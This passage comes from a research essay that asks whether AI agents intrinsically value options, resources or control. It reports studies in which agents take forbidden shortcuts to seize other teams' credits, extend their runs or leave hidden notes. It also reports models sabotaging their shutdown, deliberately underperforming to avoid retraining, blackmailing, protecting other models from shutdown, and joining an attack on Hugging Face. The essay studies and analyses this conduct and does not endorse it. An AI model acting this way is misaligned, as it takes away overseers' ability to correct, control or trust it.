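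| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first version | Model and task pairs with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models could evidently write better when prompted to, so a lack of room for improvement does not explain the top row. They also did worse work when promised that something harmful would be funded than when promised nothing. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent stated preferences are not evidence that those preferences will motivate it elsewhere.

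By this standard, a model's stated preference for choosing its own tools does not by itself show a drive to do so. But Zhou and Ackerman's experiment does not rule out a drive for options, because it measured only one way in which a preference could affect behaviour. The promised outcomes were also fictional and concerned other people, and a model might give up reward for something in a direct choice even if it does not work harder to get it.

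Models' reports of their feelings are no more reliable a guide. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) compared ten models' ratings of how they would feel about winning or losing money with the gambles they accepted. When the models rated outcomes one at a time, their reported feelings about gains and losses were asymmetric, but their choices mostly were not. A model might therefore describe losing an option as painful and still give it up for very little money.

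A model's stated preferences can show whether it values something as a means. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used 20 short scenarios, each with two starting states that could lead to either of two end states with known probabilities. Suppose a model rates the good ending at 1 and the bad ending at 0, and the two starts lead to the good ending 70% and 20% of the time. If the model values the starts only as means, it should rate them at 0.7 and 0.2. More capable models came closer to this pattern. The same method could test whether a model values choice for its own sake if one start offered several routes to the ending and the other only one, with equal chances of a good ending. A consistently higher rating for the start with several routes would be a choice premium in the model's stated preferences. A second experiment could then check whether the model's behaviour matches.

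Another test is to leave models alone and see what they pursue. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. In 18 runs, the models either built projects, experimented on themselves or wrote about their own nature. None of these patterns involved gathering resources, but the models had only a memory store and a way to message the operator, so there was little to gather. The prompt also described them as agents designed for exploration.

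### A free-versus-forced test for AI agents

No published study appears to have given an AI agent the two-stage test used with people, monkeys and pigeons, with equal rewards and a penalty for choosing. The closest is Arghal and colleagues' maze test with useless keys, but the model could only take an object, not decide whether to have a choice. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared how people and models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose what to learn, but they too were not asked whether they wanted a choice, only which goal to pursue.

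In one possible test, an agent has to convert a file and first picks one of two routes. On the free route, it selects one of four tools. On the assigned route, the computer names a tool and the agent confirms it, so both routes take the same number of steps. Every tool does the job perfectly and earns a reward of exactly 1.00. The reward is guaranteed because a learner that gives extra weight to good surprises could otherwise overvalue its own picks. The computer assigns each tool as often as the agent has picked it, so that liking one tool doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer the free route. Everything resets after each round, and the agent must show that it understands this and knows the reward for each route.

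The experimenter then adds a bonus $b$ to the assigned route, from zero up to perhaps 0.20, and fits the agent's choices to

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{free})}{P(\text{assigned})} = s(\kappa - b) + mx.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the choice premium, $s$ measures how strongly pay affects the choice, and $m$ measures how strongly listing order affects it. The variable $x$ is 1 when the prompt lists the free route first and −1 when it lists it second. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.05, $s$ is 40 and $m$ is 1. At a bonus of 0.05, the agent picks the free route 73% of the time when it is listed first and 27% when it is listed second. The average is 50%, which correctly indicates that the agent is indifferent at that bonus.

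The experimenter needs to control position this carefully because a model that always took the first route would pick the free one half the time at every price. Its $s$ would be zero, and it would have no measurable premium. With an open-weight model that answers immediately, the experimenter can also calculate the probability of each answer from the network's internal scores, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) does, instead of estimating it from repeated choices.

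The reward must also matter to the model. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) had Claude models choose between content they preferred and rewards in coins. This is a precedent for measuring how much reward a model will give up for an option, but the paper cautions that we don't know what significance the models gave to the coins. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the experimenter can use the same reward as in training. For a chatbot, the instructions should make maximizing the total reward its only aim.

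The prompt should not favour either route. It can give them neutral names that change from round to round, avoid words such as "freedom", and state that both are permitted. Some rounds should add a remark that people love choosing or that people avoid it, to see whether the model copies that preference. Other rounds should replace the four tools with four buttons for the same tool, to identify a maximum-entropy agent, which would give something up even for duplicate options.

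An agent trained with an entropy bonus can also be used to check the method. With an entropy weight of 0.1, it should value a choice among four equally rewarded options at 0.139 more than a single option, and the test should recover roughly that premium. A network trained on reward alone, in tasks where having a choice never increased reward, should show no premium. If the test can't distinguish these two agents, a null result from a language model would be little evidence that the model doesn't value having options.

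To find out whether reward training creates a premium on choice, the experimenter would test a model, train three copies of it, and test them again with equal reward for both routes. During training, the free-choice route would earn more reward than the other route for the first copy, the same for the second and less for the third. The final test should use new tasks and names so that a copy can't just repeat a response to familiar words. The first copy would then get a long period of further training in which choosing slightly reduces its reward.

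| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The premium changes with the remark about people | The model copies what it reads |
| The premium is the same before and after training, in every copy | It came from human text or earlier training |
| Only the copy for which choosing paid shows a premium, and it fades with further training | A learned habit or an out-of-date estimate |
| Only that copy shows a premium, and it persists although choosing now loses reward | Reward training created an intrinsic value |

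Even the last result would need a check that the loss was large enough to affect training. Developers could run a simpler test by comparing versions of an ordinary model saved before and after reinforcement training. This would show whether current methods unintentionally change the premium.

Researchers should also test small networks that have never seen human text, because these networks cannot have copied a preference for choice from people. Each training run in Langosco and colleagues' experiments took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so training dozens of such networks would be affordable.

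## AI agents at realistic work tasks

One condition in the office-task benchmark by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues comes close to a useless-option test. They gave ten language models a command line and seven jobs. Files on the machine described an official way to do each job. The machine also had a shortcut that the prompt did not mention.

In three of the jobs, the shortcut gave the agent resources, such as another team's cloud credits. In three more, it kept something running past its planned stop, such as a training run or the machine that held the agent's analysis. In the seventh, it let the agent leave hidden notes for future sessions. Each model attempted every job three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program then checked the machine to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut. Agents took it in 86 runs, or 5.1%, including two that the researchers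 added to the count after reading the transcripts.

The models differed a great deal. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs, and together they accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The Gemini models' rate was 15 percentage points higher than that of the other eight models, but with only seven jobs, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 27 points. Still, whatever makes agents take such shortcuts is evidently stronger in some models than in others.

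### Useful and useless shortcuts

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the number of cases for the baseline and for the condition that blocked the official way. For the other conditions, we can work out the counts from the percentage-point differences on their project page. The counts add up to 86, as they should.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful (the baseline) | 4 |
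| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with a vague rule instead of a ban | 14 |
| The same, with a critical job | 4 |
| Critical job, and nothing carries over from the session | 3 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted and useless | 1 |
| Forbidden but useful, with the official way blocked | 37 |

The two permitted conditions matter most here because they differed only in whether the shortcut was useful. The count fell from 17 to 1 between them. If usefulness made no difference and the runs were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 6,000 tries.

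The other rows also suggest that the agents were motivated mostly to finish the job. They took the shortcut most often when they couldn't finish any other way. Calling the job critical made no difference, and neither did adding that nothing would carry over from the session, which might have affected an agent motivated to persist.

In an audit that no person has validated, three AI models read the transcripts of all 86 cases. After a further review, the audit found that the agent had used the shortcut to try to do its assigned job in 83 cases, and had tried the official way first in 74 of those. The other three of the 86 looked like scoring errors, and all came from conditions that banned the shortcut. The single case from the condition where the shortcut was useless is therefore among the 83, so even that agent may have thought the shortcut would help.

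In a follow-up, the researchers tested only the two Gemini models, on three jobs where the official way was again blocked. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When they could instead report that they were stuck and have the report accepted as a finished job, they took the shortcut in 4 of 18. One would expect this of agents that cared about finishing. But a plain reminder to report problems instead of breaking rules also reduced the count to 4, so the new way to finish may not explain the whole drop.

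### What one run in 210 can exclude

If agents took useless shortcuts at a true rate of 2.6%, there would be only about a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none in 210 runs, so a higher rate is unlikely for this mix of models and jobs. The calculation treats every run as independent, but runs on the same job or by the same model tend to turn out alike, so the real upper limit on the rate is somewhat higher. The limit also applies only to the average across the ten models. Each model had just 21 runs in the useless condition, and a model that took no useless shortcuts in those runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

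The test is also less sensitive than the experiments with people and pigeons, and could easily miss a slight preference for spare resources. Those subjects had to pick one side or the other, whereas an agent in the benchmark could ignore the shortcut, and taking it required extra commands. Even when the shortcut was permitted and useful, agents took it in only 8% of runs. The official way nearly always worked when it was open, so agents had little reason to look for another, and some may never have considered the shortcut.

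The result is evidence against a strong drive that would make an agent seek resources or control whenever it was allowed to have them, but it doesn't rule out a weak bias. The jobs were also short, so the result is weak evidence about agents that work for weeks and keep what they acquire. Those agents may have prudent reasons to hold spare options. Models with different training could also behave differently, as the gap between the Gemini models and the others suggests.

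### Resistance to shutdown

An agent that prevents its own shutdown keeps open every option it has. In 2025, Palisade Research tested whether models would do this by giving them a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with that instruction.

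Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the models behaved as they did because it was unclear which instruction took priority. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version.

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
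| An instruction to comply with any shutdown | 84% |
| An instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

A model that paused to look at a file before complying counted as a failure, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in all the other runs. When it failed to comply after the advance instruction, it always wrote in its reasoning about finishing the problems or saving its work.

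The last version comes closest to a useless-option test, because staying on does nothing for the task once the model has submitted its answers. LeCun made this point about Russell's coffee-fetching robot, and the model behaved as he predicted. It complied in all 1,000 runs, so a true rate of resistance above about 0.4% is unlikely. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

However, the model had still been told to shut down, so it might have slightly wanted to continue and obeyed anyway. A reader of the reanalysis made a similar objection to the versions with clearer instructions, arguing that a model may recognise that staying on would serve its goals and still give more weight to its instructions. The benchmark's permitted-but-useless condition is better in this respect because obedience gave the agent no reason to decline.

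The reanalysis does not explain all of Palisade's results. Chin reports that when Palisade strengthened its own instructions, most models still showed some resistance, and Grok 4 interfered in about 90% of runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4. They did try Palisade's clearer wording on their own version of the test, where it worked less well than their own wording, so the exact instructions matter a lot. Palisade also found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. We would expect this from a survival drive, but a model might also resist because it would never get to finish, or because it recognised the plot of a familiar story.

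Google DeepMind accepts that both sets of results are consistent with a mild preference for staying on. Palisade's researchers attribute much of the resistance to something like a drive to complete tasks, and say they never claimed that it came from a general wish to survive. They suggest that training on maths and programming may have rewarded models for getting round obstacles. If so, reward training strengthened a habit that makes models harder to control, but that habit would lead a model to seek control only while it had a task to finish.

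### One action, several motives

An agent may keep itself running because it wants to finish its task, has misunderstood its instructions, is acting out a story, or values staying on for its own sake. The action looks the same in each case, so an experimenter has to change the situation and see whether the behaviour stops.

*How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (Gerson Kroiz, Aditya Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that did badly on a test apparently because it misread what the testers wanted, although its low scores looked like self-preservation. The researchers told models that any model scoring above 50% on an arithmetic test would be retrained instead of released. DeepSeek R1 could answer nearly every question, yet it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. In its written reasoning, it often quoted a line saying that the testers wanted to see whether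 it could be released, and it interpreted this as a request to do badly. Two rewrites that made the testers' wishes clearer but left the consequences in the file cut the rate of low scores to 6.5% and 4.2%.

Imitation is harder to rule out, because a model may have learned the whole pattern of behaviour from people. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to prevent other models from being shut down. The models may have been copying how people protect those they care about. The researchers also suggest that the models may be generally reluctant to harm other agents. Neither explanation requires a model to want control for itself.

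The blackmail test described earlier gives mixed evidence on whether Claude was role-playing. Chin reports that Anthropic reduced Claude's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, which suggests that the behaviour depends partly on the kind of character a model has learned to be. But Claude was more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real, and one would expect the opposite if it were only playing along with a test.

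The way researchers find such behaviour can also mislead them about its cause. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whether or not anyone threatens to replace it. Researchers write 20 versions of a threatening scenario and run each one 20 times. There is about a four in five chance that the model will misbehave in three or more runs of at least one version, a rate of 15% or more. If the researchers choose that version, remove the threat and run it again, they should expect a rate of about 5%. The threat will seem to have at least tripled the rate, even though it had no effect.

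Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) took steps against this error in *Propensity Inference*. Their early scenarios usually produced no misbehaviour, so they had to revise them, but they tested each revision on random combinations of conditions and models. They then collected over 600,000 runs from 23 models. Giving a model a goal, and putting that goal in conflict with what people wanted, raised misbehaviour most consistently. Threats to replace or restrict the model had less consistent effects. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, acknowledges that a conflict may lead a model to pursue its own goal or may simply draw attention to the chance to act.

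One of their results appears to contradict the benchmark. Models misbehaved about as often whether or not the misbehaviour would achieve anything. In one scenario, a model could fail to send an email that its user had requested, but withholding it would change nothing because the user was due to meet the recipient later that day.

An intrinsic drive, a habit or a failure to notice could each produce this insensitivity. Järviniemi and colleagues say that their hints about usefulness were often subtle, whereas threats and conflicts took up several paragraphs. Most of the actions, such as hiding messages or misfiling security alerts, also had little to do with gaining options. The benchmark is the better evidence on whether agents want resources or control that they cannot use.

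Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite another study that found low rates in realistic settings. In that work, by Hopman and colleagues from March 2026, scheming was rare unless the prompt encouraged the model to act independently.

Incidents outside planned experiments can show what agents do when the stakes are real, but they rarely include a comparison condition. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scoring worked. That motive is instrumental, but the evidence for it is the agents' written reasoning, and the preferences that models state do not always motivate them.

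Testing the agents' stated reason would require similar agents that already knew how the scoring worked. If those agents showed no interest in the attack, that would support the stated reason. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. For the argument from animals to AI, those findings would be more informative than the agents' reasons, because an agent can have a sensible reason for an action that training has also made habitual.

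### Turner's predictions

These studies don't test Turner's first prediction, that agents are easier to steer towards power than towards other goals. Permission raised the number of shortcuts in the benchmark from 4 to 17, but nobody measured how far similar encouragement would move the same agents towards some other goal. Järviniemi and colleagues assigned models eight goals, such as global cooperation or business success, but power was not among them. Clear instructions stopped shutdown resistance, but that doesn't settle the question, because an agent could be easy to steer in every direction and still be easiest to steer towards power.

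The evidence is mixed on the second prediction, that agents seek power in unfamiliar situations without a larger plan. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users, which fits the prediction. But nearly all the shortcuts served the assigned job, and agents almost never took a useless one. Turner's argument requires at least some power-seeking that the job does not explain.

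The benchmark could easily miss the mild form that Turner describes, in which an agent buys a little more computing time than it needs, because the scoring records whether an agent took the shortcut but not how much it took. In one published transcript, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team to cover a shortfall of 500. In another, Gemini 3 Flash reported having 580 credits against a projected shortfall of 80. That surplus could be a safety margin or the result of choosing a round number. But if agents regularly took more than they needed, even after learning that any surplus would disappear when the job ended, that would be the kind of bias Turner predicted. The transcripts of all the runs are public, so anyone could start by counting how often agents took more than they needed.
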